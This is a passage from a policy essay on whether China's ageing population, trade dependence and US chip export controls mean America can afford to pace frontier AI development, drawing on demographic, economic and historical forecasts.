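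A collapse in welfare would be more disruptive. In the scenario she thinks least likely, a large province misses pension payments while young people are already angry about unemployment, and the government has to deal with the crisis before anything else. That could interrupt Chinese AI development, but American policy can hardly depend on it.

### Enough people to build AI

A frontier AI laboratory employs thousands of people at most. China's statistics bureau counted 272 million people with a university-level education in November 2025, and a laboratory with 5,000 researchers would need about one in 54,000 of them. If China lost a quarter of its workers, construction or farming would suffer long before such a laboratory ran short of applicants.

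China has been educating more scientists even as it has fewer children. According to Montoya and colleagues, its universities awarded 7,766 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2000 and 39,768 in 2018. The American figure rose from 26,086 to 41,071 over the same period, and China has since moved ahead. But the quality of Chinese universities varies a lot, and these totals include fields such as civil engineering that don't train AI researchers.

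The fall in births will eventually reduce the number of university-age people in China. About 18 million people were born there in 2016, and they will be 22 in 2038. The 7.9 million born in 2025 will be 22 in 2047. If half of each group went to university, the number of students born in a given year would fall from about nine million to about four million. The 2025 group is still more than twice as large as the American one, since the United States has about 3.6 million births a year.

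A shortage of mid-career people could come sooner. The Hoover Institution describes ages 30 to 49 as the peak years for innovation. China has 413 million people of that age and will have no more than 339 million in 2041. That could slow research across the economy, but I doubt it will matter much for frontier AI, because the field hires young people and needs few of them.

Where AI researchers choose to work matters more than the number of births. MacroPolo, a former think tank at the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among roughly the top fifth of these researchers, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The United States gets much of its advantage by hiring people educated in other countries.

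America could lose its advantage in attracting foreign researchers much faster than China's population will shrink, since far fewer researchers are moving to America than in 2017. If Washington makes it hard for them to come, many will work in China or elsewhere, and China's low fertility rate of 0.9 children per woman won't bring them back. Recursive self-improvement would make researchers less important in both countries, because more of the work would depend on compute.

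### Robots and the motive to automate

Economists have good evidence that ageing countries automate more. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared dozens of countries and found that differences in ageing explained about a third of the variation in how quickly countries adopted industrial robots. They argue that middle-aged people do much of the manual work in factories, so when there are fewer of them, their wages rise and machines become a better investment. Faster-ageing countries also developed more automation technology.

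A 2017 paper found no sign that faster-ageing countries had grown more slowly per person since 1990. But Montoya and colleagues cite research linking ageing to slower productivity growth in rich countries and to slower growth per person in the United States. The difference may depend partly on the jobs people do, since robots are much better at welding car bodies than at bathing elderly people. A country can also grow richer per person while its total output, which pays for armies and data centres, falls behind that of other countries.

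China is automating quickly. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, more than half the world's total. Chinese factories made 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28% more than the year before, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. This number is much larger partly because it includes exports, and the two organisations may not count the same machines. China started from a low base. In 2018 the Hoover Institution reported 68 robots per 10,000 workers there, compared with 631 in South Korea.

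AI could extend automation to work that requires sight, judgement or conversation, so ageing gives Beijing a stronger motive to adopt it than Washington has. The EIU, the research arm of the Economist Group, also expects labour shortages to push China towards automation. These shortages are a reason to build cheap, reliable systems for factories and hospitals, in line with the AI Plus programme, but a much weaker reason to build the world's most capable model.

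For now, China's motive to automate is mixed because it has too few jobs for its graduates. Zang expected youth unemployment of 15% to 19% in 2026, and a government that fears unrest may hesitate to automate office work. The pressure to automate will grow in the late 2030s, when many older workers retire and fewer young people replace them.

Eberstadt rightly responds that America can use AI and robots too, but machines that replace workers help most where workers are scarce. They would also reduce the value of America's advantage, a labour force that Montoya and her colleagues expect to grow by about 13% between 2020 and 2050.

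How far China's ageing justifies patience depends on how capable AI becomes. If AI can soon do most human work, as many people in the race debate expect, China can replace its missing workers with chips and electricity. If AI turns out to be much less capable, the shortage of workers will hurt China badly, but a Chinese lead in AI will also be less threatening. Ageing helps America most between those extremes, where AI adds to national power over decades and still needs many people to put it to use. This middle case is close to what one would expect from Jeffrey Ding's account of earlier technologies.

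### Older rivals and older allies

The United States has an older population than China today. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*, which uses the UN's projections, counts people aged 65 and over for every 100 aged 20 to 64.

| Country | 2024 | 2054 | 2084 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | 64 | 116 |
| United States | 31 | 43 | 53 |
| Japan | 55 | 80 | 82 |
| South Korea | 29 | 85 | 122 |

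On a slightly different measure, Montoya and colleagues find that China's old-age ratio will pass America's in 2036. If children are also counted as dependants, China keeps its advantage until 2046 because it has so few children. A collapse in births reduces the number of dependants per worker for about 20 years before increasing it.

Japan already has more old people per worker than China will have until around mid-century. Its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s and its share of the world economy has shrunk, but it still makes machines and materials that chip factories can't easily do without. South Korea has had one of the lowest fertility rates in the world for years and makes most of the advanced memory that AI chips need. It is too early to say how well South Korea will cope, because its smallest year groups are still at school.

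Ageing will weaken two American allies, Japan and South Korea, almost as much as it weakens China. The OECD expects China's population aged 20 to 64 to fall by 40% by 2064, South Korea's by at least 35% and Japan's by more than 30%. Much of the Western lead in chips depends on Japanese and South Korean factories.

The United States also has a low fertility rate, about 1.6. Its population keeps growing because of immigration, which Montoya and colleagues report will be the only source of growth after 2033. The American demographic advantage thus depends on immigration policy, which any president or Congress can reverse, while the decline in China's workforce is largely fixed until the 2040s.

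## Trade dependence on both sides

People who think America has time also point to China's dependence on trade. China buys oil, soybeans and advanced chips abroad and sells much of its factory output there, so they argue it can't risk a serious conflict and couldn't keep up in AI if other countries stopped supplying it. The argument is strong for chips but weak for oil and food, since losing those would hurt China badly in a war but would hardly slow its AI laboratories. America also depends on China for minerals, and AI developers in both countries depend on factories in Taiwan.

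### Why import shares mislead

A country's dependence on a foreign supplier is the harm it would suffer from losing that supplier, even after finding the best alternative. The country might buy elsewhere, use up stocks, make the product at home or do without. Dependence on a foreign market works the same way, except that the alternatives are other customers.

Import shares leave out substitutes, such as feed imported in place of meat. Imports made up 5.7% of China's meat supply in 2025 but 84% of its soybean supply, according to *China* (2026), a blog post on the country's farm statistics. Chinese pigs and chickens eat imported soybeans, so China is less self-sufficient in meat than the 5.7% suggests.

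The soybean figure is a poor measure of China's dependence on America. The US share of China's soybean imports fell from 21% to 15% in 2025 (Manitoba Co-operator's *Brazil to raise soy sales to China after record shipments in 2025*), yet China's total imports rose. Brazil supplied 73.6% of them, or about 82 million tonnes, and would be far harder to replace. China takes about 60% of all traded soybeans (S&P Global's *Soybean markets at a crossroads* (2026)), which leaves about 75 million tonnes for all other importers. Even if China bought all of that, it would not make up for the loss of Brazil's supply. Brazil would also have nowhere else to sell that many soybeans.

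### Oil, chips and customers

Before the war in Iran, imports supplied 70% of China's crude oil. Most of those imports passed through the Strait of Malacca, which the US Navy could try to close, according to Hindustan Times' *How Xi Jinping turned oil from a weakness into a geopolitical weapon*. When the war disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, China lost access to five or six million barrels a day, about half its imports (Business Standard's *Hormuz and India's neighbours*).

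China coped well when its oil imports fell. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports*, net imports in the second quarter were 3.5 million barrels a day lower than a year before. China had been adding 1.57 million barrels a day to its stocks, and it covered just over half of the fall by withdrawing 0.36 million a day instead. Refineries covered the rest by processing less. The Center saw no meaningful decline in economic activity. Larry Hu, an economist at Macquarie, disagrees and links 90% of that quarter's slowdown in industrial production to oil and petrochemicals. By October, imports had recovered to 9.88 million barrels a day, 13.3% below a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China's October Crude Oil Imports Rise to Highest Level Since March* (2026).

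A blockade would be much harsher. If *S* is the stock, *L* the daily imports lost and *C* the daily cut in consumption, the stock lasts

*S* / (*L* − *C*) days.

Outside estimates of China's crude oil stock range from 1 billion to about 1.5 billion barrels, and the table assumes 1.4 billion. In 2025 China imported a record 11.6 million barrels a day (Troderman, 2026, *China's crude oil imports fell in the second quarter*). It used about 10.5 million of them and stored the rest.

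| Situation | Taken from stock each day | How long the stock lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.36 million barrels | over ten years |
| No imports, consumption cut by 1.6 million barrels a day | 8.9 million | five months |
| No imports, consumption cut by 4.8 million barrels a day | 5.7 million | eight months |

Pipelines from Russia would extend these times somewhat. Data centres would be among the last to be affected, because they run on electricity, which China generates mostly from coal and renewables. Gas matters little for the same reason, although China imports around two-fifths of its supply.

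China imported more than $400 billion worth of chips in 2024, more than it spent on oil (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). China re-exports many of those chips inside phones and laptops, so the total overstates its own needs. But China makes no equivalent of the best AI chips or of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China.

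Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which favours tight controls. He estimates that American-designed AI chips outnumber Chinese ones by about 100 to 1. That looks too high, because a hundred times Huawei's 2025 target of 400,000 would be 40 million chips, far more than Nvidia sells.

US leverage is also now limited to goods that China can still buy, such as older chipmaking machines, spare parts and some Nvidia chips, because Washington can't threaten to withhold what China already does without.

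China exported about $3.8 trillion of goods in 2025, equal to 18% of its output. Tariffs cut its sales to the United States by about a fifth that year, but its trade surplus still reached a record because Chinese companies found customers elsewhere. American customers now buy only about 2% of Chinese output. If Europe and Japan also closed their markets, nearly three times as much trade would be at stake, and China would struggle to find other buyers.

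### What others need from China and Taiwan

Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in small amounts in the magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles. In 2024, China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91% of them, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China therefore refines ore from other countries too, so a new mine in Australia or California doesn't reduce dependence on China until somebody also builds a refinery outside China.

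China also dominates the supply of battery materials and many cheap components. In October 2025 carmakers feared they would have to stop production because Beijing had blocked shipments from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips. Trade in such parts, like trade in rare earths, is worth very little compared with the cars that need them.

The United States and China both depend on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, including most of Nvidia's, although it now makes some in Arizona. If a war closed the Taiwanese factories, chips already in data centres would keep working, but the supply of new ones would collapse. The United States would lose more AI capacity than China, because it buys far more of these chips and China has its own manufacturer, SMIC. China's electronics exporters would still suffer badly, since they use Taiwanese chips too.

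### The rare-earth controls of 2025

In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened its chip restrictions, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China imposed controls on seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks carmakers ran short of them and paused production at some plants, as Jackson (2025) reported in *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*. On 9 October China extended the controls to more materials, battery equipment and industrial diamonds, and Trump then threatened a 100% tariff.

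The two presidents agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) gives the White House's account of the terms. China suspended the October controls for a year, dropped investigations into American chip companies and promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. The United States halved one of its tariffs to 10% and shelved an expansion of its restrictions on Chinese companies.

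The White House said that China would issue general licences, which would in effect remove the April controls. But in November 2026 Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that the licensing requirements were still in place, as was a ban on exports for American military use (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)). US officials complain that China has not kept its promises. China has extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, and on 25 November the US announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

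China's mineral controls helped make Washington withdraw a measure it had just introduced, but they did not get China the best AI chips. Washington later approved sales of Nvidia's second-best chips, though it is hard to tell whether the mineral controls influenced that decision.

Using this kind of leverage also weakens it, because customers look for other suppliers. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan reduced the Chinese share of its imports from about 90% to about 60%, but the shift took most of a decade. Trump has signed mineral deals with Australia and several Asian countries, but Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) says the new supplies will take years to arrive. China will probably keep this leverage through 2028, the period that most worries supporters of the race argument.

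### Three theories of trade and conflict

Liberal theorists argue that trade makes war too costly. In the classic statement of this view, *The Great Illusion* (1910), Norman Angell argued that conquest was no longer profitable because a victor who ruined its neighbour would ruin its own customers and debtors. The statistical evidence is mixed. John Oneal and Bruce Russett found that countries that trade more with each other have fewer military disputes, but Katherine Barbieri found that close economic ties made disputes more likely between 1870 and 1938.

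Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory may explain why the results differ. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), he argues that leaders care about future trade more than present trade. Suppose trade brings a benefit *B* if it continues, being cut off costs *C*, and leaders think trade will continue with probability *p*. The expected value of staying at peace is then

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C*.

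In a made-up example, *B* is 10, *C* is 20 and leaders value a war at −5. Peace is the better choice as long as *p* is above 50%. If the country is more dependent, so that *C* is 40, *p* has to be above 70% for peace to be the better choice. A more dependent country therefore has more reason to fight if it expects its rivals to cut it off.

Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) focuses more on coercion than on war. It argues that global networks tend to run through a few hubs, such as the SWIFT system for messages between banks. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out. A country's power to coerce therefore depends on whether it controls the parts of a network that nobody can bypass, and its overall trade balance is a poor measure of that. ASML's machines and China's rare-earth refineries are both examples of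 such parts.

### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers in 1913 and were at war a year later. Trade therefore does not make war impossible, though Angell never claimed that it did. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu defend a weaker version of the liberal theory. They note that the great powers with the closest economic ties had settled a series of earlier crises, and that the war began between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which were less integrated into the world economy. Alliances then drew in the other powers.

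Germany fits Copeland's theory poorly. He thinks German leaders feared that rival empires would cut Germany off from their markets and raw materials. Some did, but German trade was still growing fast, and in July 1914 the generals worried much more about Russia's army.

The First World War better supports Farrell and Newman's argument. According to the historian Nicholas Lambert, Britain planned to use its control of shipping, insurance, banking and telegraph cables to wreck the German economy quickly. It gave up most of the plan within weeks because the measures also hurt British firms and angered the neutral United States.

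Japan fits Copeland's theory much better. It bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and his officials turned the freeze into an oil embargo. Japan had enough oil for about two years, and less if it fought. Its naval leaders argued that every month of waiting made a war harder to win. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and soon seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

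But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the oil embargo was a response to its expansion. Japanese leaders could probably have regained the oil by withdrawing, but they refused. The embargo explains when and where Japan attacked, but not why it wanted an empire.

### What the theories imply for AI

Even if the liberal theory is right that trade gives China a good reason not to invade Taiwan, trade gives China no reason to slow its AI development, because nobody has threatened to stop buying Chinese goods if a Chinese laboratory trains a better model. Dependence could restrain Chinese AI only if other countries made trade conditional on that restraint, and they would have to accept the loss of Chinese minerals in return.

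Copeland's theory is more worrying, because American chip restrictions give Beijing reason to expect less trade in future. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argues that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan to stop American progress if they come to believe that the winner in AI will dominate for good and that they can't catch up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar argument about a Chinese government that thinks American companies are close to AGI.

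A chip embargo gives China less reason to attack Taiwan than the oil embargo gave Japan to go to war. Japan had to act before its ships ran out of fuel, whereas China can keep using the chips it has, though they will gradually fall behind. Japan could also pump oil from the wells it captured, but China would struggle to run TSMC's factories without ASML's engineers and Japanese chemicals, so it would gain little by seizing them. It might still want to disable them, but only if it believed, as some American officials do, that a lead in AI decides everything. China's published plans give little sign that it believes this.

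Farrell and Newman argue that each government will use the hubs it controls and try to escape those it doesn't. China has been doing this openly. Under a policy called "dual circulation", it aims to rely less on foreign inputs while other countries rely more on Chinese products. Chhabra sees the policy as a plan for domination. But a government that only feared being cut off would also want to rely less on foreign inputs, so the policy doesn't show which motive is stronger.

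### Whether chip restrictions sped up China's own industry

Before the First World War, Germany imported nitrates from Chile for fertiliser and explosives. When the British blockade cut off the supply, German companies replaced it by making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. They already had the process and had opened their first plant in 1913, but the blockade led them to expand production hugely.

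China's chip industry has a similar history. The October 2022 US export restrictions at first caused price spikes and job losses, then prompted an all-out government effort to make everything at home, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. In May 2024 Beijing announced a $47.5 billion fund for the industry. Morgan Stanley analyzed 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market from 2022 to 2026 and found that firms working on supply chain chokepoints became much more prominent, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*.

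But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that the state was already investing in AMEC, a maker of chipmaking equipment, in 2015. It adds that China progressed fastest in sectors with no export controls. This counts against the view that controls help China, although America and its allies chose to control the most difficult technologies, where progress would have been slower anyway.

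Chinese chipmakers can gain market share without selling more chips. The research firm TrendForce projects that they will supply 50% of China's AI chips in 2026 (CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*), up from roughly 41 of every 100 chips sold in 2025. If their sales stayed at 41 and foreign sales fell from 59 to 41, their share would still reach 50%. Chinese chipmakers plan to expand, but part of the projected increase probably comes from Nvidia's absence.

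DeepSeek's success is also weaker evidence than it seems that Chinese developers can do without American chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's efficient models as an adjustment to U.S. export controls. But DeepSeek still trained them on an American chip, the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls.

Restrictions have also held back some Chinese companies. Chinese companies filed fewer patents after Washington put them on the Entity List, its export blacklist. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American partners, and firms with more patents of their own had smaller declines. This suggests that restrictions will do less damage as Chinese companies become more capable.

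US export controls on chips have probably made China try harder but progress more slowly. Without them, Chinese laboratories would have bought more Nvidia chips and would have better models today, while Huawei would have had fewer customers and less money for research. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) concluded that the controls had given America a commanding lead in important respects, but that the effect might not last. America gains from China's dependence on foreign chips if the next two or three years decide the contest, but if it lasts into the late 2030s, the controls may by then have helped China build an industry that no longer needs those chips.

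## What long-range forecasts can settle

The reply that America has time rests on structural forecasts, which project slow-changing national variables such as population, output or trade, usually over decades. Many such forecasts about China are sound, but a sound forecast can still be irrelevant to the decision about how fast to develop AI. It should change that decision only if it passes three tests.

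1. The change it describes takes effect before the decision has done its work. If a race in 2027 and 2028 settles who leads, a smaller Chinese workforce in 2040 comes too late.
2. Its direction is clear. A weaker China might be less dangerous, or it might take more risks while it still can.
3. It changes which option is best.

The third test, whether a forecast would change the decision, is easy to overlook. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that going faster adds 3 units of danger but averts a loss of 10 units if China would otherwise take the lead. Going faster then makes sense if the chance of China taking the lead is above 30%. A forecast that lowers this chance from 35% to 25% reverses the decision, while one that lowers it from 60% to 45% is important news about China but leaves going faster as the better option.

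### Three years and fifteen years

China had 851 million people aged 16 to 59 at the end of 2025, according to official figures in Mail.ru's *В Китае зафиксировали резкий спад численности населения в 1025 году*. Bonthuis and his IMF colleagues expect a similar age group to shrink by about 1.2% a year until 2050. The losses will probably be smaller at first, so applying that rate from the start makes the reply look slightly stronger than it is.

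Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li more recently estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. The table uses the lower figure.

| | After 3 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese people aged 16 to 59 | 821 million (down 4%) | 710 million (down 17%) |
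| World AI compute, growing 2.6-fold a year | 18 times | 1.7 million times |
| World AI compute, slowing to 20% a year after three years | 18 times | about 160 times |

The figure of 1.7 million is not credible. Companies already spend nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment, and Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories' compute has grown faster than the world total because they have used a larger share of it, which they can't keep doing for long. The amount of compute added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. The last row therefore assumes an abrupt slowdown, and compute still grows about 160-fold while the workforce falls by a sixth.

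AI capability rises much more slowly than compute, so 18 times as much compute wouldn't make a country 18 times as powerful, and most of the new chips will probably be in America. But compute grows so much faster than China's workforce shrinks that the two matter over different periods. China's workforce barely changes in three years, which is about five times as long as America's seven-month lead in AI. Over 15 years China loses many workers, but nobody can say much about the AI those workers would be competing with.

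### Short and long AI timelines

The first test depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to matter much in competition between countries. Forecasts published in 2026 differ on that date by more than 20 years.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are at the early end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

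Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Several simple extrapolations then gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

This forecast has changed quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an easier milestone, fully automated coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Seven months later, he and his colleagues expected the harder milestone in 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now think is happening, and they aren't sure which part of the model was wrong. Their earlier errors were mostly overestimates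 of the pace of progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their 2025 scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, publishes forecasts at the late end of the range. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by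 80% gives an overall chance of very roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

The two groups are forecasting different things, since a company could automate AI research before it could automate every office job. The experts also answered in April and May, before METR's estimate, and some of their short-term forecasts already look too slow. They expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, but METR published a result of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

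If the AI Futures Project is right, China will have lost at most 4% of its workers by the decisive period, and forecasts of China's population fail the first test. If AGI arrives in 2050, China will have lost about a quarter of its workers and will be paying for far more pensions, so the forecasts pass. But a date that distant removes most of the reason to hurry, whatever happens to China, because a few months gained in 2027 will probably be worth little in 2050. The population forecasts therefore support patience only if AGI is distant, when the case for patience doesn't need them.

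The forecasts therefore matter most if the decisive years fall in the late 2030s or the 2040s and a lead built now would still count then. The experts' figures imply about a 20% chance that AGI arrives between 2039 and 2050. A government that relied on China's ageing would be prepared for that case but not for an earlier arrival.

A short timeline is not necessarily a reason to develop AI faster. Lifland and colleagues think their short timeline makes it urgent to pace development, because companies don't yet know how to make the system they forecast safe and China could probably steal the method for training it.

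### Whether a slowing rival is more dangerous

In *Danger Zone* (2022), the political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argue that China has become a peaking power, a rising state whose growth is slowing and which expects its relative position to worsen. They think such a state is most dangerous just after its best years, when it is strong enough to act and afraid that it won't be for long. On this view, the risk of a war over Taiwan is greatest in the 2020s, partly because China's prospects for the 2040s are bad.

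A simple calculation shows when this reasoning works. Suppose a government values winning a war at 100 and expects to lose 50 by fighting, whether or not it wins. If its chance of winning is 60% now and will be 40% in ten years, the expected value of fighting falls from 10 to −10, so it has a reason to act soon. If the chance falls from 40% to 20%, the value falls from −10 to −30, so war is unattractive now as well as later. Decline creates a motive to attack only if an attack already looks worthwhile, or if leaders expect peace to be even worse, as the German generals who worried about Russia's growing army did in 1914.

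Brands and Beckley rely heavily on Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. Beckley later studied other great powers whose booms had ended since the late nineteenth century, and found that they often looked abroad for growth. After a depression in the 1890s, the United States fought Spain and annexed Hawaii. Russia's boom ended around 1900, and by 1904 Russia was at war with Japan over Manchuria and Korea. But the American case fits the theory badly, because the country had not peaked. Its growth soon recovered, and it became much stronger.

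The opposite view is that America can wait for a declining rival to weaken. The diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that Soviet power would decay from within if America patiently contained it. He was largely right, though the Soviet Union took another 44 years to collapse. As its economy slowed in the 1970s and 1980s, it first invaded Afghanistan, then later withdrew and gave up Eastern Europe, so the case gives some support to both views.

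Larger comparisons support Kennan. Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which one great power fell behind another, and found that the declining power reduced its commitments in at least 11. Their cases differ somewhat from Beckley's, because a country can slow down sharply without being overtaken. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), Taylor Fravel found that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes, usually when the government felt insecure at home. But it never offered one over Taiwan, the dispute that matters most here.

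Chinese leaders also have to believe that China is in decline. Xi Jinping told officials in 2021 that time and momentum were on China's side. He may have been trying to encourage them, but the belief would not be absurd, because China's economy is still growing almost twice as fast as America's. If he believes it, he has less reason to gamble.

Even if Brands and Beckley are right, their theory supports rushing weapons and supplies to Taiwan more than it supports rushing frontier AI. A better AI model in 2027 will not get missiles to the island in time unless factories can build them.

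### Power transition theory

According to power transition theory, by contrast, a major war is most likely when a rising state that dislikes the existing international order becomes about as strong as the leading state. A. F. K. Organski proposed the theory in 1958, and he and Jacek Kugler developed it in *The War Ledger* (1980). Later researchers often count a challenger as an equal once it has 80% of the leader's power.

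China's output is about two-thirds of America's at market exchange rates. If slow growth keeps it there, the theory implies that the most dangerous moment will never come, while the peaking-power thesis implies that the slow growth makes the next few years more dangerous. Adjusted for China's lower prices, however, its economy passed America's in the mid-2010s, so the theory would place the most dangerous moment ten years ago. The theory is of little help until someone decides which measure of power to use.

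Graham Allison popularized a related idea, the "Thucydides trap". In *Destined for War* (2017), he listed 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened a ruling one, and counted 12 wars. Critics dispute many of the cases. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, its economy was only about a fifth the size of America's, so it was not close to overtaking the United States. One of the four peaceful cases is Germany's rise since the 1990s, when it was an ally of Britain and France. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century without a war.

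Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino argued in 2009 that power transitions are rare and more often result from great wars than cause wars. If that is right, even an accurate forecast of when China will overtake America would be almost useless for judging the risk of war.

### When China was supposed to overtake America

Economists have not accurately predicted when China's economy will overtake America's. In 2003 the investment bank Goldman Sachs started the trend of forecasting a date, with a paper on Brazil, Russia, India and China. The Centre for Economics and Business Research (CEBR), a London consultancy, publishes a new date most Decembers, and Bloomberg Economics has made its own estimates.

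| Forecaster | Published | When China's output passes America's |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 2003 | 2041 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2007 | 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2022 | around 2035 |
| CEBR | 2019 | 2033 |
| CEBR | 2020 | 2028 |
| CEBR | 2021 | 2030 |
| CEBR | 2022 | 2036 |
| Bloomberg Economics | 2023 | mid-2040s, and only briefly |

The early forecasts were too cautious. Goldman Sachs predicted in 2003 that China's economy would pass Japan's in about 2015, but it did so in 2010. The bank and others then raised their expectations just before China's growth began to slow. In 2020, CEBR moved its date for China overtaking America forward by five years because China had recovered faster from the pandemic. Within two years, it had moved the date back by eight years.

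The dates move so much partly because of arithmetic. If America's output is *R* times China's, and China gains on it by a fraction *g* each year, China catches up after

log(*R*) / log(1 + *g*) years.

*R* is now about 1.5. If China gains 3% a year on America, it catches up in 14 years. At 1.7%, the rate implied by the IMF's growth rates for 2027, it takes 24 years, and at 1% it takes 41. If China gains nothing, it never catches up. Forecasts of China's size vary much less than these dates. In 15 years its output would be 104%, 86% or 77% of America's in the first three cases. Those percentages are more useful than a date, because a country's power doesn't jump when its output passes 100% of its rival's.

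Exchange rates and inflation matter as well. China's inflation-adjusted growth was faster than America's every year, but its output relative to America's fell from about three-quarters in 2021 to about two-thirds because American prices rose faster and the yuan lost value against the dollar.

Pessimistic forecasts need the same scrutiny. The demographer Yi Fuxian predicted in 2024 that China's growth would slow to 3% by 2028 and fall below America's between 2031 and 2035 (Ma, 2024, *U.S. economic growth will eclipse China’s by 2031*). Yi noted that no country had managed 4% growth over the 12 years after people over 65 reached 15% of its population, and that rich countries had averaged 1.8%. China passed 15% in 2023 and officially grew by 5% in both 2024 and 2025. Those two years don't refute his forecast, since ten of the 12 remain. But most of the countries in his comparison were already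 rich when their populations aged, while China is poorer and can still grow by adopting methods invented elsewhere.

### Why population is easier to forecast

The United Nations has also sharply cut its population projections for China. In 2019 it projected 1,402 million people in 2050 and 1,065 million in 2100. In 2024 it projected 1,260 million in 2050, which is 10% lower. It also projected that China would lose 786 million people by 2100, according to Sun (2024), which would leave about 633 million, 41% below the 2019 projection. Errors for different countries partly cancel out, so the UN's projection for the whole world in 2100 fell by only 6% over a decade.

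Nearly all of the change for China comes from births. Nicholas Eberstadt's 2018 paper for the Hoover Institution used UN projections in which Chinese fertility rose from 1.6 children per woman to just over 1.7. He called that assumption "highly debatable", and the rate has since fallen below 1. Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025* (2026) reports that births fell from 10.62 million in 2021 to 7.92 million in 2025. At a fertility rate of 1.65, the same women would have had about 14 million babies that year.

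That is a large error, but none of the six million missing babies would have turned 15 before 2040. Eberstadt noted that almost four-fifths of the Chinese people expected to be alive in 2040 had been born by 2018. A forecaster looking 15 years ahead is therefore mostly counting people who are already alive. If births are 20% lower than expected for 15 years, the population ends up about 24 million, or less than 2%, smaller than expected, and the size of the workforce is unaffected.

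Growth forecasts have no such foundation, because most of the factories, inventions and policies that will matter in 15 years don't exist yet. An error of 1.5 percentage points a year leaves output wrong by 25% after 15 years. That is a cautious figure, about half the difference between China's growth in 2025 and the rate Yi expects in the early 2030s. The economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers found in 2014 that a country's growth in one decade is a poor guide to its growth in the next, and that unusually fast growth tends to fall back towards the world average, a pattern that forecasters ignored when they assumed China's boom would continue.

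Population forecasts can still start from bad data. The Pardee Center for International Futures' *Country Profile* puts China's population at 1,419 million in 2026 and 1,409 million in 2030. China's official count was 1,405 million at the end of 2025, about 14 million below the projection's starting point. That gap is larger than the ten-million decline projected over the four years, so it's worth checking the latest count before using the forecast for near-term trends.

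### What happens if AI replaces workers

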